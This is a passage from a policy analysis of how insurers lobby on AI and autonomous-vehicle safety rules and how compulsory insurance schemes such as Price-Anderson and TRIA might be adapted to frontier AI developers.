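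Insurers like state regulation less when it becomes stricter. In March 2025, 18 states were considering AI bills that NAMIC thought too broad. That month it published an analysis attacking the idea of "algorithmic bias", meaning that a program treats some groups of people unfairly (NAMIC 2025). Suppose an insurer's program charges homeowners in one ethnic group $1,800 a year on average and everyone else $1,500. A test based on outcomes would flag the difference. NAMIC calls such tests unreliable, because insurance law requires premiums to match risk and the first group may have older roofs. A critic could answer that a program can learn past discrimination from its data, and the averages alone don't show which explanation is right.

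Insurers have money at stake in this argument. Black customers sued State Farm, which had earlier gone to court for air bags, over AI that they say discriminates against them (Hilton 2025, in *NAMIC*). They cited a survey of 800 homeowners in which Black policyholders faced more delays with their claims.

Insurers asked for much less in Rhode Island, where a bill would regulate how health insurers use AI to decide what to pay for. In March, APCIA and the state's insurance federation, RIIF, wrote that they appreciated the bill's goals but feared that its definition of "insurer" would accidentally include companies that insure houses and cars (APCIA and RIIF, 2026). They sent the committee a corrected definition.

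### Driverless cars

In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the draft SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state rules that limit the introduction of automated driving if the manufacturer had prepared a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. NAMIC criticised both parts in its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026). It thought the override might reach state rules on licensing and insurance, and that the safety case looked less demanding than the assessments manufacturers already make voluntarily. APCIA opposed the bill "as currently written" because it would override state laws (Insurance Journal, 2026).

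On 4 February NAMIC gave the Senate Commerce Committee its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026). It opposed approving driverless cars without "proven validation of safety" through a process visible to federal and state officials. It also asked for public crash data and for states to keep deciding who is liable. According to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026), APCIA made similar requests and added that car owners should control the data their vehicles generate.

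NAMIC supported a bill called the AV Safety Data Act. Companies already report crashes under an order from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The bill would write that requirement into law and also require companies to report total miles driven, every collision that injures someone outside the car, and unplanned stops, including those that block emergency vehicles. Mileage makes it possible to compare crash rates. A company with 20 crashes in 2 million miles has ten per million, compared with three per million for a company with 30 crashes in 10 million miles.

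NHTSA can change its order by itself and has amended it three times, but only Congress could repeal a statute. By supporting the bill, NAMIC was therefore asking Congress to make a safety rule harder to remove, which is quite close to what a constituency does. NAMIC also had its own use for the data. In 2019 its board approved principles on automated vehicles, one of which is that insurers should have crash data for underwriting and setting prices.

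Insurers also have a financial interest in keeping liability under state control. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a policyholder's car, and her insurer pays $50,000 for repairs and medical bills. Under ordinary state law, the insurer can try to recover that money from the taxi company. If Congress made the company immune, or let it avoid liability by citing its safety case, the insurer would bear the loss. In this dispute, insurers' interests mostly align with the public's interest in careful manufacturers.

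NAMIC soon softened its tone. In January it said complaints about outdated safety standards should lead to updates, and it opposed "challenges for the sole purpose of delays". Carmakers were suing over the automatic braking rule at the time, although NAMIC did not name the case. Three weeks later it said only that the answer was "not necessarily wholesale elimination", and dropped its criticism of the safety case.

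On 10 February a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill would still limit the authority of state and local governments, and that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, had withdrawn her support and voted against it. The same day NAMIC commended an "improved" framework for automated vehicles. NAMIC may have won changes that satisfied it, but its praise for a bill that nearly half the panel thought inadequate suggests that insurers settle for less than the strictest rule available.

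In April, the insurers' crash-test institute, IIHS (2026), asked NHTSA to keep the reporting order, the only national crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles, and to clean up the data. For a study comparing driverless cars with human drivers, its researchers had discarded 25% of the separate incidents because no crash had occurred, the car was off the public road, or a person was driving. They then discarded 78% of the rest as less serious than the crashes people normally report to the police, which left about 165 of every 1,000 incidents.

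IIHS asked for standardised monthly mileage by location, a single up-to-date record for each crash, and an end to companies redacting entire crash descriptions. It also suggested reporting fewer minor crashes, which would reduce the companies' paperwork. A carmaker would find this combination harder to dismiss than a demand only for more reporting.

In July APCIA set out its position to the insurance legislators in APCIA's *Insuring Autonomy* (2026). It wants:

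- clear safety standards for automated vehicles, with few exceptions to existing safety laws and none to the rules on protecting people in a collision;
- cars that record what the automated system was doing, as a substitute for a driver's memory;
- a separate insurance requirement for manufacturers that applies while a highly automated system is driving;
- neither blanket immunity for manufacturers nor strict liability for manufacturers or owners.

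Strict liability would make compensation simpler, but APCIA prefers current fault-based law, which it thinks can adapt if insurers can get the data. Its members include companies that insure drivers and companies that insure manufacturers, so strict liability for either group would cost some members money. APCIA also described the British approach, under which the owner's insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer.

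These positions satisfy the second test for a constituency, which is being organised. They also partly satisfy the fourth, since the 2026 statements closely follow NAMIC's principles from 2019. The third test is harder to satisfy. Insurers objected when Congress threatened state authority, but a letter to a committee costs much less than the lawsuit over air bags.

### Chatbots and the most advanced models

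A Maryland bill would let people harmed by AI sue its developer for defective design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product, and would let them sue deployers as well. In *Testimony of American Property Casualty Insurance Association* (2026), dated 25 February, APCIA opposed the bill but said it would drop its opposition if insurers and their affiliates were exempted.

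A week later, APCIA made the same request about a bill on chatbots, in a second *Testimony of American Property Casualty Insurance Association* (2026). The wording was so similar that one sentence named the earlier bill by mistake. APCIA said there "may be a need" to regulate AI in industries without a regulator of their own, but it took no view on whether developers should be liable.

The first bill could have changed what APCIA's members pay. In the earlier example, a freight company's AI agent ruined $2.4 million of vaccines, and its insurer paid $2 million. If a law like Maryland's let the customer sue the developer too, and a court held the developer responsible for half the loss, the freight company would owe $1.2 million. Its insurer would pay $1.1 million after the deductible, saving $900,000. But the bill could also bring more lawsuits against deployers, and some members may insure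 developers. All the members could agree on an exemption for insurers, which may be why APCIA asked for nothing else.

It is unclear whether insurers have taken a position on the main bills about the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. These include New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, the federal FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813, which sets up a system of private verification organizations. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A California Legislature analysis lists Fathom, a non-profit group, as the bill's source, so the proposal did not come from an insurer. Only the committees' lists of supporters and opponents can show whether insurers took a position on it or on the other three bills.

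### Clear liability, or a government backstop

Kevin Kalinich testified at a Senate hearing on 30 July 2025 for Aon, which is a broker rather than an insurer (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). He asked for a principles-based national framework that would leave states room to experiment and make clear who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake. He also wanted companies to be open about what goes into and comes out of their models so that insurers can price the risk. He said some professional liability policies already excluded decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithms.

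Kalinich contrasted the European Union's AI Act, which critics accuse of stifling innovation, with the SAFETY Act, a 2002 American law. The SAFETY Act limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology to the amount of insurance the government requires them to hold. Aon had advised the government on that law.

An AI version could make developers safer if approval depended on good safeguards. It would also resemble a cap on damages, because victims could recover no more than the insurance the government required the developer to hold. Kalinich's testimony was mostly about making AI insurable. As a broker, Aon gains from a large market whether the underlying risk is high or low, as long as insurers are willing to cover it.

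Some industry officials want a government backstop, which is a promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. The Wall Street Journal's report of this, as carried by the Hindustan Times, does not name the officials, so they may work for AI companies, insurers or both.

A government backstop would weaken an insurer's reason to defend a safety rule. The insurer in the earlier example faced a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing $500 million to a single AI failure. A rule that prevented the failure saved it $10 million a year in average losses and $40 million in the cost of holding capital. If the government paid everything above $100 million, taxpayers would carry most of the risk. The insurer's average loss would fall to $2 million a year and its capital cost to $8 million, so the rule would save it only $10 million a year.

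Without a backstop, however, the insurer might not sell the cover and would then have no financial stake to protect. The government could make up for some of the lost incentive by charging for the backstop or by paying only when the insured company had met a safety standard.

### Why cars and not chatbots

The table gives the recorded positions of insurers, agents and brokers by date.

| Date | Who | Whose AI | What they asked for | Reason they gave |
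|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | NAMIC | Insurers' | No tests for algorithmic bias in pricing | Premiums must match risk |
| June 2025 | PIA (agents) | Insurers' | No freeze on state AI laws, or an exemption for insurance | States already regulate insurance well |
| July 2025 | Aon (broker) | Everyone's | National principles and clear liability | Insurers need predictable law to price AI |
| January 2026 | NAMIC | Carmakers' | A narrower override of state law | States should control licensing and insurance |
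| February 2026 | NAMIC and APCIA | Carmakers' | Proof of safety, crash data, state control of liability | Safety and public confidence |
| February and March 2026 | APCIA | Insurers' | Exemption from two Maryland liability bills | Insurance regulators already supervise them |
| March 2026 | APCIA and RIIF | Insurers' | A Rhode Island bill limited to health insurers | The drafting was too broad |
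| April 2026 | IIHS | Carmakers' | Mileage figures and cleaner crash records | Comparison with human drivers |
| July 2026 | APCIA | Carmakers' | Safety standards and insurance for manufacturers | Victims may struggle to get compensation |

Cars are the only product of another industry for which insurers have sought specific AI safety requirements. One reason is that insurers already pay for crashes. They insure more than 250 million American vehicles, and NAMIC expects over 7 million crashes this year. When a driverless car hits a policyholder, her insurer can't avoid the claim by adding an AI exclusion, because she wasn't using AI. By contrast, a general liability insurer can often exclude the risk from a client's chatbot.

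Insurers are also free to criticise carmakers, as State Farm did, but less free to criticise chatbots, because many of their business customers use them. Insurers use chatbots too, which is why APCIA approached the Maryland bills as a potential defendant would. Driverless cars could also shrink the market for car insurance, whereas chatbots aren't expected to shrink the market for general liability cover.

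Habit and organisation probably matter as well. Car insurers have their research institute and staff who know the road safety agency. NAMIC has published papers on liability for automated driving and spoken at dozens of conferences. An insurer that wanted to comment on the safety of a frontier model would have to start from almost nothing, and its competitors would benefit from what it spent.

Cyber insurers could help test these explanations. Like car insurers, they cannot easily exclude the risk and have few customers who build the technology, but they have no equivalent of the car insurers' institute. If they began to press for safeguards on AI developers, the ability to exclude a risk and who the customers are would look more important than having an institute. If they did not, even after several large losses, having an institute would look more important.

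Insurers may also influence safety rules without lobbying. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that companies that lose their AI cover will demand better safety standards so that insurers return. She cites cyber insurers' insistence on multi-factor authentication as a precedent. But customers who lose cover could ask for limits on lawsuits or a backstop instead. Small companies may also stop using AI, a risk she acknowledges for Europe.

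### Start-ups that earn money from a standard

Start-up insurers have a clearer interest in AI safety standards than most large insurers. AIUC, for example, with its AIUC-1 standard, is the kind of service provider that Patashnik and Zelizer found to defend reforms.

Suppose a law makes certification compulsory, and a start-up sells 1,000 certificates a year at $20,000 each. If the government repeals the law and half the customers leave, the start-up loses $10 million of revenue a year. The ordinary insurer in the earlier example lost $20 million once and then raised its prices. The start-up cannot recover its loss that way, because higher prices would drive away more customers, who no longer need a certificate. It therefore passes the first test more easily than a large insurer.

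There is little to judge on the other tests. AIUC's best-known advocacy consists of studies, including Trout's, that present insurance and standards as ways to make AI safer. The start-ups are small and young, and no government has yet repealed a rule their business depends on. Their larger backers could provide money and lobbyists but would lose little if AI certification disappeared.

A start-up that issues certificates also has more to gain from a requirement to hold one than from a demanding test. If a regulator proposed replacing the start-up's test with a tougher public one, the start-up might oppose the change as strongly as it would oppose repeal. Start-ups are therefore plausible supporters of compulsory certification, but it is doubtful that they would support a higher standard. If the law recognised several certifiers, more companies would have a reason to oppose repeal, but the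 certifiers could also compete for customers by making their tests easier to pass.

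## Compulsory insurance laws and proposals to extend them to AI

Insurers can avoid most AI risk by adding an exclusion to their policies, which may be why they have lobbied on driverless car safety but not on chatbot safety. A government can remove that option by making companies buy cover, forbidding insurers to exclude certain harms, and deciding who pays for losses that would bankrupt an insurer. American laws on nuclear power, cars and terrorism each do some of this, and proposals for compulsory AI insurance draw on all three.

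### Nuclear power

In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. The companies feared an accident that would cost more than they were worth, and insurers had no accident records to base prices on. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry insurance and limited how much they could owe the public for an accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and enforces the Act. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this second layer self-insurance, because the industry, not insurers, provides the money. If that money runs out, each owner may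 owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. Beyond that the owners owe nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more.

| Who pays | Most they can pay | $5bn accident | $30bn accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0bn | $4.5bn | $15.0bn |
| The same owners' 5% surcharge | $0.75bn | $0 | $0.75bn |
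| Victims, unless Congress helps | No limit | $0 | $13.7bn |

In the $5 billion accident, each reactor's share is $47 million. The regulations, as published on eCFR, cap the industry's charge at $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the owners would pay over two years. Every year they must also prove they could pay, for example with a bond or a letter of credit. If an owner fails to pay its share, the NRC can pay instead and claim the owner's property. It can also suspend or revoke the licence of an owner without enough cover.

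Some smaller reactors need less cover. The amount is $185 for each kilowatt of heat the reactor may produce, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the nearby population. A reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat would need $18.5 million of cover in a remote place and $37 million next to a city. A law on AI insurance could similarly require more cover from a company whose model is used in hospitals or power grids.

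American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of American insurers and reinsurers, is the only seller of the private cover. Trout describes how ANI's nuclear engineers inspect plants and give each one an "Engineering Rating Factor", which ANI uses to set the premium. In 2025, the average premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit, and $1.5 million across all sites. With about 54 sites, the pool collects roughly $80 million a year, so a single full claim would use up six years of premiums.

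The scheme's main test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million of cover available and sent staff to advance living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, uses nuclear insurance as a model for AI and predicts that insurers will lobby for stricter regulation. The nuclear record gives this prediction only limited support. ANI spoke in favour of renewing the Price-Anderson Act at congressional hearings in the early 2000s, as expected, since the Act created its market. But it is unclear whether ANI has ever campaigned to keep a safety rule for reactors. Other American insurers have little reason to, because ordinary property and liability policies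 all exclude nuclear accidents. ANI may have had little need to, since the NRC has its own inspectors and the plants have been safe enough for premiums to stay low.

The reactor owners probably did more. Within a year of Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares them with one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of this effort *Hostages of Each Other*. The owners were probably afraid that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power altogether. Shared assessments are a less likely motive, because in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor.

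Congress extended the Act in 2024 until the end of 2065, so its supporters won't have to defend it for decades. The liability cap benefits reactor owners more than insurers, whose payments already stop at $500 million.

European countries that follow the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, use public money for the upper layers of compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum amounts as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries jointly. It warns that a similar scheme for AI would face disputes over what counts as an AI incident. A reactor accident has an identifiable site and operator, and its radiation can be measured, but if an AI agent helps a criminal attack a hospital, the developer, the hospital and the criminal might disagree about whether the AI caused the harm.

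### Cars and terrorism

Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance. Massachusetts was the first, in 1927, and for decades the industry opposed such laws in other states. Insurers expected that a state that made people buy insurance would also make insurers accept bad drivers, and would hold down prices because voters could not avoid paying them. The industry's opposition is an important exception to the theory that insurers like compulsory purchase.

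The same industry later fought for air bags, as earlier sections describe. Compulsory insurance laws were separate from car safety standards, so insurers could support the standards whatever they thought of the laws. Compulsory cover may still have encouraged that support by giving insurers millions of customers whose crashes they had to pay for, but fire insurers campaigned for building codes without any such law.

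The federal government shares the cost of the largest terrorism losses. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002 to restore coverage. Insurers must offer terrorism coverage to business customers, who may refuse it. After a large attack, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion.

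Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in those lines and an attack costs it $700 million. The insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the other $400 million. It charges the insurer no premium for this coverage, although it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

Insurers' associations lobbied to renew the TRIA subsidy alongside property owners, who needed the cover to get loans. Congress has renewed the law four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It lapsed for twelve days at the end of 2014 before Congress revived it. But TRIA does not set security standards for buildings, so it gave insurers no safety rule to defend. Its record mainly shows that insurers will lobby Congress repeatedly to keep a benefit they receive every year.

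### What AI laws require now

No jurisdiction seems to require developers of general-purpose AI models to carry liability insurance. The closest requirement is in California, where companies that test driverless cars on public roads must show that they can pay $5 million in damages, though they can use a bond or their own money instead of insurance. The main AI laws and bills of 2026 rely on outside auditors rather than compulsory insurance.

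California's Senate approved the final version of SB 813 on 30 August by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to the legislative history on the tracking site GovBuddy. Weil had written at the end of July that the bill had failed. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

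The bill that passed is much weaker than the one Weil criticised. An early version would have let private bodies certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law drops that presumption. A state agency has until 2028 to write criteria for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), and no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit, a passed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. IVOs may take fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

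Insurers have no guaranteed role in writing these criteria. The agency must consult, as appropriate, auditors, universities, AI companies, labour and consumer groups and standards bodies, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Insurers would have to ask to be included among the "other relevant stakeholders". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

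Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs in a trial from July 2027 to June 2030, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) April analysis of the bill, which later became law. A developer can use an IVO's verification as evidence only when a private person sues over injury or property damage, and only for the kind of harm the IVO checked. The developer loses this right if it was reckless, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO had ordered. The state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes a harm that the checks should have prevented. Separately, companies that use AI can apply to the state for a presumption that they comply with consumer protection and privacy law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

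The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which differs from the California and New York laws on advanced models mainly by requiring independent outside audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. An auditor that approves a dangerous developer can lose its reputation, but it doesn't pay the victims.

The federal FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would go further. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, it would require large developers to undergo annual audits and publish their safety plans, and the very largest would also need continuing assessment by IVOs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor, says the Commerce Department would license the IVOs and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Weil says linking this scheme to insurance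 would take only an amendment, which implies that the bill does not do so now.

The European Union has changed liability itself through its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Only individuals can claim, so the customer whom a chatbot told to mix two cleaning products could sue under the directive, but the company whose vaccines spoiled could not.

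The directive does not require anyone to buy insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of its AI liability proposal, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive should still give insurers more reason to prevent accidents, since legal arguments about the developer's conduct will help them less.

### An insurer in place of the verifier

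Weil would keep private verification but have insurers do it. The government would decide how much cover a developer must carry and check that insurers could pay claims, while the insurers would judge whether the developer was safe. They could hire the same specialists as an independent verification organization (IVO), or pay an independent firm, and write their requirements into the policy. Unlike an IVO, an insurer that approved a careless developer would pay for the resulting harm.

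The policy would run for one year and cover the whole company, so ordinary updates to a model would not need a new contract. Starting a much larger training run, or publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run it, would require a new assessment. The price would depend on things an insurer can see before any accident, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely customers use the model. A developer whose systems were hard to examine would pay more.

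An insurer also wants to win customers, so it has some of the IVO's temptation to be lenient. It collects the premium now and may not pay a claim for years. Trout expects insurers facing a broad requirement to charge low prices at first to gain customers and data, then wait to see what happens. Financially weak insurers could be especially tempted because they have less to lose, so the government's check on their finances would be very important.

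Weil's proposal would do more to make developers careful than to create defenders of public rules. Insurers would write most of the safety requirements themselves, leaving few public rules to defend. Weil wants the government to oversee the most extreme risks directly, because insurers would not include them in premiums. For the same reason, insurers would lose little if the government dropped that oversight.

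### How much cover, and for whom

Trout compares two ways of writing the law.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few of the most advanced developers |
| Which harms | All sorts, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Largely up to the insurer | None for the named catastrophes, such as attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons |
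| Who may sell | Almost any insurer, including captives | Financially strong insurers, no captives |

He prefers the narrow version. Under the broad one, insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small accidents that customers and ordinary lawsuits already discourage. They would also hurry to exclude AI from their other policies and sell that coverage separately. The narrow version would make one specialist insurer study a few companies and a few terrible outcomes, much as ANI studies reactors.

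Insurers told Trout that they might offer a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic risks, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million limit would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The table compares this with the price of $300 million of other cover, at the rates he reports and at ANI's average rate.

| Cover | Price as a share of the limit | Yearly cost of $300 million |
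|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.05% to 0.5% | $150,000 to $1.5 million |
| Nuclear accidents, site with one reactor | 0.22% | $660,000 |
| Technology companies' professional mistakes | 0.3% to 3% | $900,000 to $9 million |
| Catastrophes caused by advanced AI | 6% to 10% | $18 million to $30 million |

At 8%, the insurer would collect $24 million a year and need more than twelve years of premiums to pay one full claim. Much of the premium would compensate the insurer for holding spare capital and for not knowing the odds, so the rate does not mean that insurers expect a disaster every twelve years.

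The largest developers could afford this. A $30 million premium would be 0.3% of the $10 billion that such a company might raise for computing power. Getting enough cover is the greater difficulty. Trout thinks that insurers would probably not sell much more than $500 million of cover, so a law requiring $2 billion could leave developers unable to comply. He calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory". Weil is less concerned about a developer that has to slow down because its practices make the premium unaffordable, since a correct price is supposed to have that effect. The two positions conflict only if insurers won't sell the required cover at any price.

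Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association, a worse alternative, if they don't. Such an association is a pool through which regulators make insurers cover a risk together. The mutual would be cheaper because it returns its surplus to members, and AI companies could lend it engineers. American nuclear insurance has both a pool, ANI, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which plant operators own. The mutual sells the $1.06 billion of cover that the NRC has required since Three Mile Island for cleaning up an operator's own site.

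The mutual is the better choice for reducing accidents, if Trout is right, but it is a poor defender of public rules that bind its own members.

A compulsory pool would have much more to lose. Suppose it covers five developers for $2 billion each, and a safety rule keeps the chance of a full claim at 1% a year for each developer. The pool expects to pay $100 million a year. If the government repeals the rule and the chance doubles, the expected cost rises to $200 million a year. One-year policies have about six months left on average, so a pool that could reprice at renewal would lose about $50 million. If a regulator then kept the pool's prices at the old level for two more years, the total loss would be about $250 million, and the pool could not leave the market or exclude the risk.

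Insurers have the strongest reason to defend a safety rule when the law takes away their other ways of protecting themselves. But that is also when they would most like to get rid of the insurance law, as car insurers did. A pool in this position might lobby for the safety rule, for higher prices or for its own abolition, and higher prices would probably be the easiest to get.

### Losses that nobody can insure

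Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times the money available under Price-Anderson. An AI disaster could cost as much as Covid-19. Insurers would pay only part of a loss that bankrupted them, so they are judgment-proof too and cannot charge properly for it.

Weil suggests several remedies. Developers could share liability for a catastrophe, as reactor owners do. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the disaster that almost happened. The law could require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, which would help the public even when the premium did not reflect the danger.

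Under shared liability, an AI company could owe far more than a reactor owner. Suppose five developers each carry $300 million of insurance and one causes a $3 billion accident. After that developer's insurance pays, each of the five owes $540 million. After a nuclear accident of the same size, owners would owe about $26 million per reactor. Developers facing such large bills for one another's accidents would want strict rules for each other, and they would understand the technology better than any insurer. They might also want rules so expensive that smaller competitors could not enter the market, or a law limiting what they owed.

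For the largest losses, CSIS proposes a government backstop introduced in stages, along with a database of AI incidents. TRIA's backstop also changed in stages, leaving insurers with more of the risk over time. In 2003 an insurer paid losses equal to 7% of its premiums, and the government paid 90% of the rest. The insurer in the earlier terrorism example would have paid $133 million of its $700 million loss, compared with $300 million under the later terms. An AI backstop could also shift risk to insurers gradually, so that they entered the market early and gained a larger stake in safety as they learned to price the risk.

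The government could also charge for its promise. Trout warns that a compensation fund with a flat charge creates the worst moral hazard, and cites the American oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. Michigan's fund for leaking fuel tanks had the same fault. A charge that varied with safety test results would be better, but the government would then have to judge the risk, which it hoped to leave to insurers.

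Incident reporting may be the public rule that insurers are most likely to defend. If a safety rule is repealed, insurers can charge more at renewal, but higher premiums do not replace missing data. Car insurers have already asked Congress to make crash reporting for driverless cars permanent. The FRONTIER Act would require AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask for copies. Insurers would have a stronger reason to defend this requirement if the law also gave them access to the reports, at least in anonymized form.

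### Captives and liability shields

Nuclear regulations allow an owner to satisfy the NRC with "adequate resources" of its own instead of an insurance policy. An AI law could easily copy this gap, and the largest developers could then submit financial statements and buy no insurance. Trout expects them to use captives, which are insurers they own, if the law lets them. In either case, no outside insurer would have money at stake, so none would have a financial reason to defend safeguards for the companies that matter most.

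A loosely worded ban on captives could be evaded, because an outside insurer can issue a policy and then pass all the risk to the client's captive through reinsurance, keeping only a fee. To prevent this, the law would have to make the outside insurer bear a minimum share of each loss. With a 25% share of a $2 billion policy, for instance, it could lose up to $500 million.

Liability shields are more attractive to insurers. Suppose an insurer's clients face ten injury claims a year of $1 million each, and victims win half. The insurer pays $5 million. If courts presumed that certified companies had taken reasonable care, and victims then won only three of the ten, the insurer would pay $3 million for the same number of accidents. Competition would force the insurer to pass much of this saving on to clients at renewal, but it would still prefer a predictable defence, so it would have some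 reason to protect the certificate that provides it.

The saving does not depend on whether the certificate is any good. Weil objects that a shield replaces a developer's general interest in avoiding harm with a narrow interest in earning the shield. A shielded developer's insurer would have the same narrow interest and might defend an easy test as firmly as a demanding one. Connecticut's version is safer because verification is only evidence, and a company that ignores corrections loses its verification.

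Price-Anderson shields the nuclear industry differently, by capping its liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear than those of nuclear accidents. That makes a sensible cap hard to set. If it is too low, developers stop worrying about the worst outcomes. Trout thinks a high cap would do little harm, because once possible losses are enormous, raising them further doesn't make insurers or their clients much more careful.

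### Private rules instead of public ones

If insurers regulate AI developers well, governments may never build the expertise to do it themselves. Trout accepts this danger but argues that private and public rules can also support each other. The threat of government action discourages private regulators from becoming lax, and insurers can try out a safeguard before asking for a law, as they did with air bags. Nuclear regulation is evidence for his view, since the NRC and ANI inspect the same plants. But the NRC was already a powerful regulator that could close reactors. AI developers face no equivalent regulator, and an insurance law could easily become an argument against creating one.

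Insurers may also work against better standards. Negligence law compares a company with what others in its industry normally do, so if one developer adopts an expensive new safeguard, a court may later find the others negligent for not having it. Trout favours a single insurer for the whole industry, but he thinks such an insurer might oppose new safeguards because it would have to pay the additional claims. Strict liability would remove this problem.

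Another worry is that compulsory insurance would fund a stronger lobby against victims' rights. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people balance insurers' lawyers within bar associations, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that Deng and Zanjani found little sign of insurers' influence on tort reform. The reply is only partly convincing. The point about bar associations comes from a 1963 article and does not concern legislatures, which have passed the biggest limits on lawsuits. Deng and Zanjani's results also don't rule out insurers' influence, as an earlier section explains.

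### If a government tries to repeal the insurance law

The narrow law would be easy to attack. Five developers paying $24 million each in premiums would save $120 million a year if it were repealed, while their insurers would lose $18 million a year if they kept 15% of premiums as profit. The developers would also have more lobbyists and could argue that the premiums helped foreign competitors. The insurers would be a single pool or mutual that most of the industry ignored.

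A broad law would have many more supporters. If it required 100,000 companies that use AI to buy cover at $5,000 a year, insurers would collect $500 million and earn $75 million at the same profit rate, and independent agents might earn about as much in commission. No single customer would save enough from repeal to pay for a campaign, although their trade associations might. Agents were the fire insurers' best lobbyists, and they would have commissions to protect here too, but Trout expects this kind of cover to do the least for safety.

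A legislature could combine the two by requiring modest cover from many deployers and much higher cover from the few largest developers. The same insurers would provide both and bear a minimum share of every developer's losses. The deployers' insurers would then have agents, customers and profits to defend, as well as a direct interest in how the developers behaved. The drawbacks would be more complicated rules and less of the specialist attention that makes ANI effective.

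The law could also make the insurance requirement and any government backstop expire whenever the public safety standards did, so that insurers would have to defend the standards to keep their market. TRIA's expiry dates brought insurers back to Congress each time, but only for money. But a legislature can remove such a link in the same bill that weakens the standards, and a developer's lobbyists would probably offer to let insurers keep the compulsory premiums if they stopped defending the standards.
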